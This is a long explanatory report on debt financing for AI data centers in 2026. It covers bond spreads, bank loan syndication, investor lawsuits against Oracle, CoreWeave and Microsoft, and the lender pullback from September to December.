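A company's spread can rise because it has sold a lot of bonds, even if investors don't think it is more likely to default. Many bond fund managers compare their returns with an index that weights each company in proportion to its debt. Oracle had about $95 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index before the February sale and $117 billion in June. Its weight rose from about 1.2% to 1.5% of a market of roughly $8 trillion.

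Funds that copy the index automatically buy more Oracle bonds as Oracle's weight in it rises. Other funds choose their own holdings and limit how much they put into one company. Suppose Oracle's debt doubled to $234 billion, or 2.9% of the market, and funds with half the market's money could put no more than 2% into one company. Those funds could hold only about $81 billion, so the other investors would have to hold the remaining $153 billion, or 3.8% of their money. If Oracle defaulted and repaid only half its debt, those investors would lose 1.9% of their portfolios, compared with 0.7% at today's weight. They would want a higher spread for taking that risk, however unlikely they thought a default was.

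Limits on an industry work the same way and affect even companies that have borrowed little. Eufinger and Sakasai estimate that AI-related debt already makes up about 15% of the US investment-grade market. A fund that has reached its limit for AI has to sell some Meta bonds before it can buy Alphabet's. Alphabet and Meta have excellent credit, but they pay extra to attract buyers because there is so much AI debt. To find new investors, hyperscalers have been selling more bonds in other currencies.

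Morgan Stanley thought the expected supply of new bonds was driving most of the movement in bond prices in mid-2026. The market's reaction to Oracle's June results partly supports this. Oracle reported higher capex than expected and its shares fell as much as 13%, but its bonds rose because it repeated that it would sell no more bonds that calendar year. "Ambiguity is what widens spreads," Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring, told Mutua. But Oracle also planned to sell shares and take prepayments from customers, which would make default less likely.

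Insuring Oracle's debt against default cost more than twice as much as insuring the debt of Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, although they were also borrowing huge amounts. Most of that gap probably reflects Oracle's higher debt and its dependence on OpenAI. The supply of new debt explains less of it.

If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell its bonds, and its $117 billion of debt would move into a US market for high-yield bonds and loans worth about $3 trillion. CoreWeave and many data center developers borrow in that market and would have to compete with Oracle for the same investors. In July a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley called this a medium-term risk, not an immediate one.

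### Banks try to sell their loans

Banks that arrange a large construction loan usually commit the money first, then sell portions to other lenders. A bank with a $4 billion limit on its exposure to Oracle might commit $6 billion to a project, expecting to sell at least $2 billion. If it cannot sell that much, it has no room to lend to the next Oracle project.

JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of the $38 billion in loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, and some banks reportedly offered them at a discount to buyers outside banking, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by August banks had been looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on several Oracle projects. The Texas and Wisconsin loans and an $18 billion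 package for New Mexico total $56 billion.

The difficulty went beyond Oracle. In April a group of banks was selling $3 billion of loans for a Meta-backed data center in Ohio. The French bank Société Générale was considering a significant risk transfer, in which a bank keeps a loan on its books but pays credit funds or insurers to bear part of the losses if the borrower defaults. This frees the bank to lend more. But Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers data center deals riskier than most such transfers, because they depend on a handful of companies and construction may run over budget.

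Banks can also plan from the start to move the debt into the bond market. In August a group led by Morgan Stanley was preparing $15 billion of financing for a site in Hubbard, Texas, where Anthropic would be the tenant and Google would guarantee its rent and power commitments. The banks intended to replace their loan with bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the money. Colliander reports that the bonds would probably get a junk rating because Google's guarantee, like the one at Lake Mariner, does not cover the construction period. Bond investors would therefore bear the risk of delays and cost overruns that the banks wanted to avoid.

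Banks had already committed to lend to the Texas and Wisconsin projects, so the slow sale of those loans was mainly a problem for the banks. It affected developers who had not yet signed loans more than it affected those two projects, because the banks they approached had less capacity to lend.

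## 2026: investors sue over AI spending and debt

The bondholders who sued Oracle in January 2026 wanted compensation for securities that had lost value, as WorldCom's bondholders had. They did not ask a court to stop any construction. Shareholders of Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft also sued during the year. US law gives such investors two main claims, and their chances differ greatly between the two. Which claim they can use depends mostly on what they bought and how the company sold it.

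### Section 11: false documents in a registered sale

A company that sells bonds or shares to the US public must normally file a registration statement with the SEC, describing its business, finances and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that document misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid a false impression. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Buyers must prove the misstatement or omission, but they do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive, and they usually do not need to have read the document.

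The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed the document and the underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. This is called the due diligence defense. After the WorldCom ruling, banks that ignore red flags will probably struggle to prove it. An underwriter generally owes no more than the total price of the securities it sold.

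Damages start from the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price. Suppose a pension fund pays $100 for a bond that is worth $95 on the day the fund sues. If the fund keeps the bond, it can claim $5. If it sold the bond for $93 before suing, it can claim $7. If it sells for $98 during the case, its claim falls to $2, but selling for $90 does not raise the claim above $5.

Defendants can subtract from damages any part of the price fall that they prove had another cause. This matters for long bonds, which lose a lot of value when interest rates rise. If the yield on a new 40-year bond that pays 6% rises by half a percentage point, its price falls by about 7%. If defendants prove that higher government bond yields caused the whole rise, the buyer recovers nothing.

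Investors can bring these claims in state courts, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that defendants cannot move such class actions to federal court.

### Section 10(b): fraud

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to nearly any purchase or sale of a security, whether or not the company registered it. Investors can base a claim on anything an executive said publicly, including an answer on an earnings call. To win, they must prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that whoever made it intended to deceive or was reckless, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it. Courts usually presume reliance for widely traded shares, on the theory that the market price reflects what the company has said.

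Intent is often the hardest part to prove. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, requires investors to set out facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the company's internal documents. Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good* reports that a New York federal judge dismissed a suit against UiPath, an automation software company, because the shareholders had not shown that anyone intentionally inflated the share price.

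The 1995 law also shields a company from liability for a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Established companies have the same protection against Section 11 claims. The protection covers "we expect revenue to grow 30%" but not "we have the cash to pay for this year's construction," which is a statement about the present. AI builders talk to investors largely about the future, so lawyers on both sides spend much of their effort arguing over whether an executive's statement was a forecast.

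Investors also find it hard to bring a fraud claim over a company's silence. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors suing under the main Section 10(b) rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A company may therefore face less legal risk if it never discusses its largest customer than if it does so selectively.

### Why most data center bonds fall outside Section 11

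A Section 11 claim requires a registration statement, and a Rule 144A bond does not have one. The 1933 Act also lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus without proving intent, but the Supreme Court limited that claim to public offerings in 1995. Buyers of the Hyperion, Lake Mariner or Michigan bonds would therefore generally have to prove fraud under Section 10(b), or find a claim in state law or in their contracts. They could gain a Section 11 claim if the borrower later exchanged the bonds for registered ones, which some companies do.

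An investor who lends directly to Meta gets better legal protection than one who lends to a special purpose vehicle building a campus for Meta. The people who wrote these rules assumed that large institutions could protect themselves. A buyer as big as Pimco can demand documents and better terms before it lends, but a smaller fund that buys the same bonds a month later cannot.

The rules also give banks a reason to prefer private bond sales under Rule 144A. If lawsuits over registered bonds become expensive, some borrowers will probably sell private bonds instead, at a higher interest rate. Building would then cost more, but borrowers might not build less.

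### "May" borrow more

Oracle faces three of the five main suits, two from bondholders and one from shareholders.

| Suit | Court | Law | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan v. Oracle | New York state court | 1933 Act | Judge refused to dismiss, December 2, 2026 |
| Sterling Heights pension fund v. Oracle | Tennessee state court | 1933 Act | Filed July 1, 2026 |
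| Barrows v. Oracle | Federal court, Delaware | Section 10(b) | Last brief on dismissal due December 18, 2026 |
| Masaitis v. CoreWeave | Federal court, New Jersey | Section 10(b) | Investors had until March 13, 2026 to ask to lead the case |
| St. Clair Shores pension fund v. Microsoft | Federal court, Washington State | Section 10(b) | Filed June 12, 2026 |

The Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued on January 14 on behalf of investors in the $18 billion of notes that Oracle sold in September 2025. The defendants are Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer and 16 underwriting banks. The offering documents warned that Oracle "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". According to Insurance Journal, the bondholders call this warning false because Oracle was already planning to borrow more. They argue in their complaint that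 Oracle needed a "significant amount of additional debt" for its AI data centers (Treasury & Risk, 2026).

A warning that something may happen can mislead people if it is already happening. For example, a home seller who knows the roof leaks misleads the buyer by saying only that it may leak.

The bondholders also allege that Oracle hid its "heavy dependence" on OpenAI, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*. In August 2025 Oracle had $455.3 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue for services it has not yet delivered. The bondholders say about $300 billion of this, or 66%, came from OpenAI. Oracle had attributed the increase in these obligations to "certain significant cloud contracts".

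Oracle declined to comment when the bondholders sued, but it has some good arguments. The $38 billion of loans that the bondholders say surprised them went to Vantage, the developer, not to Oracle. OpenAI had also confirmed its $300 billion contract about two weeks before the notes went on sale, so Oracle can argue that buyers already knew how much it depended on OpenAI. The bondholders can answer that Oracle's rent repays Vantage's loans, and that Oracle later sold another $25 billion of its own bonds.

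On December 2 Justice Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the case. According to a reading of the decision that Ehsan cites, Borrok wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" about where its new contracts came from. CFi.CN's *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026) reports that Borrok found it plausible that Oracle had misled buyers about its overall credit and the value of the notes. A judge assumes at this stage that the investors' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not decide whether Oracle misled anyone. The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, although Oracle can appeal.

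### What Oracle knew about OpenAI

The City of Sterling Heights Police & Fire Retirement System, a Michigan pension fund, sued Oracle over the $25 billion of notes the company sold in February 2026. The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky the OpenAI deal was* (2026) summarizes the claim. Oracle told investors that its contracted revenue had risen from about $97 billion to more than $523 billion in a year. The fund says nearly all of the growth came from OpenAI, and that Oracle did not disclose that OpenAI had missed its own revenue and user targets. The fund also says OpenAI's finance chief had privately doubted whether OpenAI could pay for all the computing it had ordered.

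This complaint is narrower than the Ohio Carpenters', and perhaps stronger. The bond market knew by February 2026 that Oracle depended on OpenAI, so buyers would struggle to claim that the dependence surprised them. OpenAI's missed targets, however, bear on whether it can pay Oracle. The fund will still have to show that the registration statement needed to mention them. Oracle could respond that OpenAI's internal targets were not Oracle's to disclose, and that a customer can miss an ambitious target and still pay its bills.

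Oracle declined to comment, and no court had ruled on the claims when The Next Web reported on them in July. Other buyers of the February notes may still sue. They must file a Section 11 claim within one year of when they discovered the error, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the sale.

### Oracle's shareholders

Barrows v. Oracle is a fraud case about Oracle's shares. Two European fund managers, SEB Funds and Sparinvest, now lead the case and filed an amended complaint on July 14, 2026. According to *Oracle Corporation*, a page from Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors, they allege that Oracle's executives assured investors between June and December 2025 that higher capital spending would quickly bring in more revenue and that the company had the funds to pay for it.

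The promise of fast revenue growth looks like a forecast, which the 1995 law protects. The investors have a better chance with the statement about funding, because they say it described Oracle's "present ability" to finance its operations and capital spending. They still have to prove that the executives knew the statement was untrue or were reckless about whether it was true.

The shareholders say they learned the truth in stages. On September 24 Oracle sold the $18 billion of notes, some not due for 40 years. The next day analysts at Rothschild advised clients to sell the shares, and the price fell by more than $22 over two days. In December Oracle reported negative free cash flow of $10 billion, raised its capex forecast by $15 billion, and then disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments. The shares fell again on December 17, 2025, on news that Blue Owl was not funding the Michigan site,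 according to Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025).

The shareholders' account somewhat complicates the bondholders' case. The shareholders say the market learned that Oracle needed to borrow heavily when it sold notes in September, while the bondholders say the documents for that sale concealed this need. Both can be right, since a company can disclose that it is borrowing $18 billion and hide that it needs far more. Oracle's lawyers will presumably still argue that anyone who bought its 40-year bonds knew that its cash was not covering its plans.

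Oracle had until September 16 to ask the court to dismiss the case. The last written argument on that request is due on December 18, so the court will probably not rule before 2027.

### Late buildings at CoreWeave

Raymond Masaitis, a CoreWeave shareholder, sued the company and three of its executives in January 2026. He alleged that CoreWeave had overstated its ability to meet demand and understated how much it relied on a single data center developer, Core Scientific, which it was then trying to buy, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) by Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors.

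Core Scientific's shareholders rejected CoreWeave's offer to buy the company in October 2025. On November 10, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a developer was behind schedule. Its shares fell more than 16% after its chief executive conceded that the developer's delays affected more than one building. In December, The Wall Street Journal reported that bad weather had delayed a site in Denton, Texas, by several months and that revised designs had delayed others.

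The Journal also reported that Core Scientific began warning about delays nine months before CoreWeave cut its forecast. That would be around February 2025, before CoreWeave went public. If the report is true, it is the best evidence that CoreWeave knew about the problem while it was promising capacity. CoreWeave might reply that builders often warn of delays and then make up the time.

Section 11 would have been of little help to buyers of CoreWeave's shares, although the company registered its first share sale and they could in principle have sued under that section without proving intent. Section 11 measures losses from the offering price, which was $40. The shares rose nearly 350% after the offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026), and were still worth more than $40 after they fell. A buyer who paid $150 in the summer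 therefore needs Section 10(b).

In this case the construction delays came first and the lawsuit followed.

### Microsoft's shareholders complain about too much spending and too little capacity

On January 28, 2026, Microsoft reported quarterly capex of $37.5 billion, above the $34.3 billion analysts had expected, and slower growth at Azure, its cloud business. That brought its six-month capex to $72.4 billion, compared with $88.2 billion for the whole previous fiscal year, according to Glancy Prongay's *Microsoft Corporation*. Microsoft's shares fell 10% on January 29.

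The City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System, another Michigan pension fund, sued Microsoft in June. The fund says Microsoft hid problems with its Copilot assistant, including weak usage and a shortage of computing capacity (The D&O Diary, *Microsoft Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit*, 2026). It also says Microsoft blamed slower Azure growth on capacity constraints caused by diverting resources to Copilot and AI research (The Daily Record, 2026).

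Microsoft had not yet responded when The Next Web's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* appeared. The fund will have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled investors, and a disappointing quarter does not prove that. Even if the fund wins, the case seems unlikely to discourage building. The shareholders object to the cost of the data centers, but they also complain that Azure did not have enough of them. Microsoft could reduce its legal risk by describing its shortages more frankly while spending just as much.

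### Fifteen cases and $385 billion

*Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that works on such cases, counts 15 AI-related suits in US federal courts in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Five of the 2026 suits involved data centers. All 15 included a Section 10(b) claim, and only one also included a Section 11 claim. The count excludes the two Oracle bondholder suits because they are in state courts.

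AI cases were 13% of suits in the half year but 73% of Cornerstone's disclosure dollar loss index, or $385 billion of $529 billion. The index adds up the market value each company lost around the end of its class period, the time when investors say the company misled them. Microsoft's class period ended on January 28, and its shares lost about $357 billion in market value the next day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure growth and AI spending* (2026). If Cornerstone's figure for Microsoft is close to that, Microsoft accounts for more than 90% of the AI total, and the 73% mostly reflects one very large company's one-day loss.

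The index is not an estimate of damages either, because it counts every share and the whole fall in market value. Investors who bought before the class period cannot claim, and some of the fall may have nothing to do with anything the company hid. Suppose a company loses $100 billion of market value. If the class bought 30% of the shares, and half the fall came from the news that the company had concealed, the damages are $15 billion.

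Investors then settle for a small part of the estimated damages. Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues report in *Securities Class Action Trends* that in the first half of 2026 the median Section 10(b) settlement was $23 million and the median recovery was 5.4% of estimated damages. At that rate, $15 billion of damages would yield about $800 million, but very large cases usually settle for a smaller share. All 39 class action settlements in that half year, across every industry, totaled $2.2 billion, which is less than Microsoft spends on capex in a week.

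Many cases never reach a settlement. Courts dismissed 56 in the same six months. In July a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders suing Boeing could not proceed as a class without explaining how they would measure the inflation in Boeing's share price. The ruling does not bind the courts hearing the Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft cases, but the companies' lawyers will certainly cite it.

### Do lawsuits slow building?

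The direct cost to Oracle is small compared with its capital spending. If the September notes fell 5% because of what Oracle left out, the Ohio Carpenters' class could recover at most about $900 million before interest. That equals about six days of Oracle's capex, which was $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026. A settlement at 5.4% of damages would cost $49 million. Section 11 cases can settle for more than that because investors do not have to prove intent. WorldCom's investors reportedly got more than half of what they sought, and half of the damages here would be $450 million. The February notes add another $250 million of possible damages for each 1% fall.

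Oracle's shareholders could claim more in damages than its bondholders could. Oracle has nearly 3 billion shares outstanding, so when its share price fell $22 over two days in September 2025, it lost more than $60 billion of market value, although only part of that would count as damages. According to Robbins Geller, the largest securities class action recovery ever was $7.2 billion, over the collapse of Enron. A recovery of that size would equal about 8% of the $95 billion that Oracle may spend on capex in its current fiscal year, and insurance would probably cover a little of it. The median case that settles takes 3.7 years, so a typical settlement of these suits would come in late 2029 or 2030.

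CoreWeave has less room to absorb a settlement, but $23 million would equal only about three weeks of its 2024 net interest expense. Its lenders can do it much more harm by raising its interest rate one percentage point.

A pending suit did not keep buyers or underwriters away from Oracle's notes. Within weeks of the Ohio Carpenters' filing, Oracle offered its $25 billion of new notes and received as much as $126 billion of orders. Its capex for the year then came in above its forecast. Oracle might have sold the notes at a slightly lower rate without the suit, and one company is not much evidence of whether pending suits close the bond market.

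Studies of other industries do find some effect. *The Effects of Securities Class Action Litigation on Corporate Liquidity and Investment Policy* (Arena and Julio, 2015) found that US companies more exposed to securities class actions hold more cash and reduce capital expenditure. *Shareholder Litigation, Reputational Loss, and Bank Loan Contracting* (Deng, Willis and Xu, 2014) found that companies pay more for bank loans and accept stricter terms after shareholders sue them. The effect of a suit is hard to separate from the effect of the bad news that prompted it, since lenders would react to the news anyway. If the findings carry over to AI, they matter most for neoclouds and developers, which have little spare cash and need a new loan for nearly every project.

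Higher insurance prices are a weaker limit on AI computing. Companies insure their directors and executives against such claims, and premiums may well rise as AI cases multiply. But an extra $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Oracle's capex. Higher premiums would matter more to a small developer, which might also find it harder to recruit directors.

Underwriters have more reason to change their behavior. They earned $75 million for selling Oracle's February notes, or 30 cents per $100. At that rate, the 16 banks that sold the September notes would have earned about $3.4 million each if they had split the work equally. A 5% fall in the notes' price would expose each bank to about $56 million in damages. If a bank had a 6% chance of paying that full amount, its expected damages would equal its fee. Due diligence lowers that chance, but the banks would have to investigate Oracle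 and also OpenAI, a private company that owes them no information. If they refused to sell bonds until they had seen a customer's accounts, a lab in financial trouble could hold up borrowing by the companies that build for it.

Discovery may reveal some of that information anyway. Oracle has still not given a dollar figure for OpenAI's share of its contracted revenue, which has grown to $664 billion, and Ehsan expects the case could make details of the contract public. Courts often let companies keep commercial terms confidential, so investors may see only fragments. Lenders might charge Oracle less if those details show that OpenAI must pay even for computing it does not use, but they would charge more, or stop lending against OpenAI's orders, if OpenAI can leave cheaply.

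Some investors are also suing lenders. Cornerstone counts four suits since December 2025 involving business development companies, which are funds that lend to businesses and often sell their shares to the public. In three of them, investors accuse the funds of overstating the value of their loans or other investments, or their success in restructuring them. Cornerstone does not connect these cases to data centers. But a private credit fund has less to lend when it has to mark down its loans or its investors want their money back, and data center developers have come to depend on private credit.

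## September to December 2026: lenders pull back

Lenders began asking AI builders for better terms in the summer of 2026, months before a judge first ruled on any of the Oracle suits. The change appeared first in high-yield bonds. Dong, citing Morgan Stanley, reports that all four high-yield data center bonds issued between July and late September sold below face value or with some other discount, compared with only three of the previous ten. One of the four came from Zenith Arc, a developer backed by Fluidstack and the investment firm Coatue. It borrowed at 99.5 cents on the dollar for a data center that the trading firm Jane Street will rent. Once trading began, the bond's yield rose above that of older bonds with the same rating.

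### September: what CleanSpark's discount cost

CleanSpark sold $2.276 billion of notes (CleanSpark, 2026) for its Meta project at 98.5 cents on the dollar, one of the deepest discounts in a year. The notes are due in 2031 and will help pay for a campus in Sandersville, Georgia, according to NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026).

A buyer who pays $98.50 receives $7.875 in interest each year and $100 at the end of five years. Paying $98.50 instead of $100 for the same interest adds about 0.12 percentage points to the yearly return, and the extra $1.50 at the end adds about 0.26. The yield is therefore about 8.25%, the figure reported in 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), a Chinese news item on the sale.

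That calculation assumes CleanSpark repays everything in 2031, but the company promised to repay some principal in installments. If it repaid a fifth each year, buyers would recover the $1.50 sooner and the discount would add about 0.6 points to the yield. Judging by the reported yield, the installments are probably small or come late in the term, or whoever calculated the yield ignored them.

The discount was a one-time cost of $34 million for CleanSpark, while the interest costs $179 million a year. The general rise in yields probably cost it more than the discount did. In June, Cipher, another former bitcoin miner, was selling $810 million of junk bonds at 6.25% for a Texas site that Amazon will rent for 15 years, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*. Both projects have a hyperscaler with excellent credit as the tenant, though they are not identical.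 The two-point difference between the two bonds comes to about $46 million a year on CleanSpark's.

Even so, investors ordered nearly $10 billion of CleanSpark's notes, more than four times what it was selling. Investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it, but CleanSpark could probably have borrowed more at 8.25%. Applied Digital, another high-yield developer, had paid more in an earlier $2.35 billion sale. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advised it, lists that sale at 9.25% and 97 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 10% over five years.

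### Oracle's notice in New Mexico

In September Oracle gave a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl company developing Project Jupiter, a large New Mexico data center due to open in 2028. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a company from a contractual obligation, or lets it perform late, because of events outside its control. A source told Reuters that securing the power was Oracle's own responsibility (*Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). Oracle said the project was still on schedule, but its shares fell about 4%.

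Banks had lent $18 billion to the project, and lenders feared that Oracle might use the clause to avoid paying for a building without electricity. The contract seems to prevent that. Reuters' source said Oracle could not end the lease under any circumstances and was responsible for the debt costs. Dong's sources described the loan as well structured.

Oracle would probably bear most of the cost of a delay, because it would owe the debt costs on $18 billion of loans while it waited for the site. Blue Owl would mainly wait longer for its full return. It has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9% on it during development, rising to about 11% once the site is finished. The notice lets Oracle pay the lower rent for longer. The two-point difference comes to about $60 million for each year of delay, but Blue Owl will still receive the higher rent for the full period originally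 planned.

The notice still made lenders more careful about other projects, where contracts might protect them less. One banker told The Information that some banks might demand stronger protection or reassess the risk of such loans. Société Générale, MUFG and the Japanese bank SMBC had already become more cautious about data center lending. Each had helped lead at least one of the largest loans for Oracle's sites, so developers could not easily replace them with smaller banks.

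### October: a single borrower at more than 11%

AI-related leveraged issuance, meaning high-yield bonds and loans to similarly risky borrowers, came to only $5 billion in October, according to a Morgan Stanley report summarized in Chinese in 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026). All of it was a loan to Volta, the borrower behind the Anthropic-backed project in Norway, yielding more than 11% and so costing at least $550 million a year.

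The total is less extreme when compared with earlier months. Companies had sold about $55 billion of AI-related high-yield bonds in the first nine months of the year, or about $6 billion a month, though including risky loans would raise that average. The number of borrowers changed more than the amount borrowed. Only one company borrowed, and it took out a loan at a very high rate instead of selling bonds.

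Investors could also earn high returns on existing bonds. By late October, yields on some data center junk bonds had reached double digits and prices of riskier AI companies' debt were falling sharply, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which reposts a Forbes article. An investor who can earn 10% on bonds for a half-finished data center has little reason to accept 8% on bonds for one not yet started.

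Nebius dropped its planned high-yield bond that month and borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup instead. It can spend the loan on data centers and chips, so dropping the bond did not by itself stop construction. But the loan is secured, which gives Citigroup first claim on the assets Nebius pledged. Later unsecured lenders would recover less if Nebius failed, so they will probably charge higher interest.

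Selling shares was difficult too. SB Energy and Nscale, which are developing data centers for OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly filed to list their shares, but by the end of September the timing was unclear. Anthropic had expected to publish its own filing as early as September but had not done so. Dong attributes part of the difficulty to turmoil in the government bond market. Investors also had doubts about individual companies, and The Information reported that Nscale's unbuilt data centers had weakened its pitch for a listing. Delayed listings make borrowing harder because they leave developers with less of their own money to put into projects when lenders ask for more of it.

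### November: the elections and the selloff

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, along with many state and local offices in Republican strongholds, including some in Texas. Investors expected closer oversight of data centers. On November 5 the companies in the technology-dominated Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion of market value. They recovered some of it the next day.

Reuters reported on November 9 that banks eager to finance AI projects a few weeks earlier had become reluctant. Two sources said the change had happened within days and that some lenders hesitated even when Google or Anthropic provided a backstop. A guarantee of the tenant's rent does not help if a local government halts construction, or if a bank already has as many data center loans as it wants. At JPMorgan, a category of property loans that includes data centers had grown to $29 billion, or 12% of the bank's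 commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier.

Lenders still considering deals examined them more closely. They tested whether projects could survive a recession and looked for clauses that would let large customers reduce or end their commitments.

The strongest companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had raised $67 billion since late October, bringing hyperscaler borrowing for the year to $296 billion, according to Goldman Sachs figures in MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). Goldman published those figures on the day of the selloff, so they do not show whether investors kept lending afterward. Oracle's inclusion is surprising because it had told investors it would sell no more bonds in 2026, though it may have borrowed in another form.

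Those companies were paying more than other investment-grade borrowers. On November 5 the spread on investment-grade AI bonds was about 148 basis points, compared with 77 for the rest of the market. On a $10 billion bond issue, that difference costs about $71 million a year. Not all of the gap reflects doubts about AI. Hyperscalers have sold many 40-year bonds, and investors usually want a wider spread on longer debt. Oracle's weaker credit also raises the average.

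QTS, the Blackstone-backed operator, found it much harder to sell debt in November than in August. In August it had sold $3.9 billion of investment-grade bonds for a Microsoft-linked site in Georgia, and investors had ordered about $23 billion, according to Bao (鲍), in *科技基建融资代价高昂*. Those bonds yielded 7.228%, nearly a percentage point more than Cipher's junk bonds two months earlier. In November QTS cut a sale from $800 million to $300 million in the private placement market, where companies sell debt directly to a few large investors. The Business Times reports that QTS had already raised billions there through at least two sales in 18 months.

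Some US banks tightened terms for reasons largely unrelated to credit. Citigroup and JPMorgan proposed a chip-export clause for a loan to Bridge Data Centres that could grow to $6.6 billion. The clause could let the banks declare a default if Bridge broke US rules. Bridge had previously sold computing to Megaspeed, a company under US investigation over alleged chip smuggling, which Megaspeed denies. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their loan terms, according to Dina.

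### December: high-yield sales restart

Two developers returned to the high-yield bond market on December 7. The Korean news site Newspim (2026), citing Bloomberg, described this as the end of a two-month gap.

An Applied Digital subsidiary proposed $1.49 billion of notes due in 2031 for a 150-megawatt building in Boyce, Louisiana, on a campus leased to a Meta subsidiary. It had not set an interest rate and warned that the sale might not go through (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived*). Part of the money would repay a bridge loan, a short-term loan used until longer-term financing is ready. Applied Digital took that loan on November 20, two weeks after the selloff, so at least one lender was still willing to finance a project with a Meta lease.

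TeraWulf's offering was larger, at about $5.25 billion of five-year bonds. The company would add about $1 billion of its own money and construct three data center buildings on a former aluminum smelter site in Hawesville, Kentucky. Anthropic would rent them under 20-year leases worth about $19 billion. These details come from Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market summary.

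Google would backstop Anthropic's rent until Anthropic had held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects around 2028. The buildings should be finished by then, so bondholders could lose the backstop soon after the rent begins, but only if Anthropic had become a much stronger borrower. If Anthropic's rating later fell, bondholders might have neither Google's backstop nor a highly rated tenant when the bonds came due.

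### Why lenders pulled back

Lenders were already demanding better terms in September, so the elections and the November selloff cannot have started the pullback, although some investors may have anticipated them. The amount of new debt was probably the main cause of the early change. By early November Morgan Stanley had counted $646 billion of AI and data center debt for 2026, three times the total for 2025. By Bank of America's count, which is narrower than Eufinger and Sakasai's, AI companies' share of the US investment-grade bond index had risen from 2.73% at the start of 2025 to 5.14%, so more funds were probably close to their limits on AI debt.

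Higher Treasury yields made borrowing more expensive for everyone, but they do not explain why AI borrowers' spreads widened more than others'. By November, ten-year hyperscaler spreads had risen 50 basis points, about 30 more than spreads for strong industrial companies. Higher Treasury yields may also have drawn investors away from risky developers. A banker told The Information that investors who once accepted slow projects and inexperienced developers could now earn similar returns on safer bonds. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in September that heavy borrowing by technology companies was itself helping to push Treasury yields up.

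Fear of construction delays best explains why a strong tenant no longer guaranteed cheap debt. Meta's credit is excellent, but CleanSpark's lenders first had to rely on CleanSpark to finish the building. Oracle's notice made the same risk more visible. Lenders may also charge more for sites that a power shortage would have delayed anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much of the delay comes from higher borrowing costs.

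The elections added to that fear. Morgan Stanley expected companies that depend on high-yield debt to have more trouble getting power and construction permits. The brokerage Baird thought construction delays or moratoriums could hurt Oracle and CoreWeave. But political limits on new data centers might help investors who already own AI bonds, because companies that build less also borrow less, so fewer new bonds would compete with existing ones.

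Doubts about demand for AI have the weakest support. Reuters reported changing sentiment about AI's growth, and CoreWeave's shares were down 35% for the year, but a neocloud's shares can also fall because its borrowing has become more expensive. None of these deals ran into trouble because a tenant wanted less computing. At the end of September, Wallstreetcn published a report that OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Morgan Stanley left its forecast of hyperscalers' 2027 capex unchanged after the elections.

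### Which projects stopped

No major project is known to have been canceled between September and early December because lenders refused to finance it. Most known effects were higher costs or different sources of funding.

| Borrower and project | What happened | Effect on construction |
|---|---|---|
| CleanSpark, Georgia, for Meta | 8.25% yield and installments | More expensive |
| Oracle and Blue Owl, New Mexico | Force majeure notice over power | Possible delay, which Oracle denies |
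| Volta, Norway, with Anthropic's backing | Loan at more than 11% | More expensive |
| Nebius, several uses | Bond dropped, $3.5 billion bank loan taken | No known delay |
| QTS, refinancing | $300 million raised of $800 million sought | None, because older bank debt can stay |
| Bridge Data Centres, loan under negotiation | Chip-export clause proposed | No known delay |
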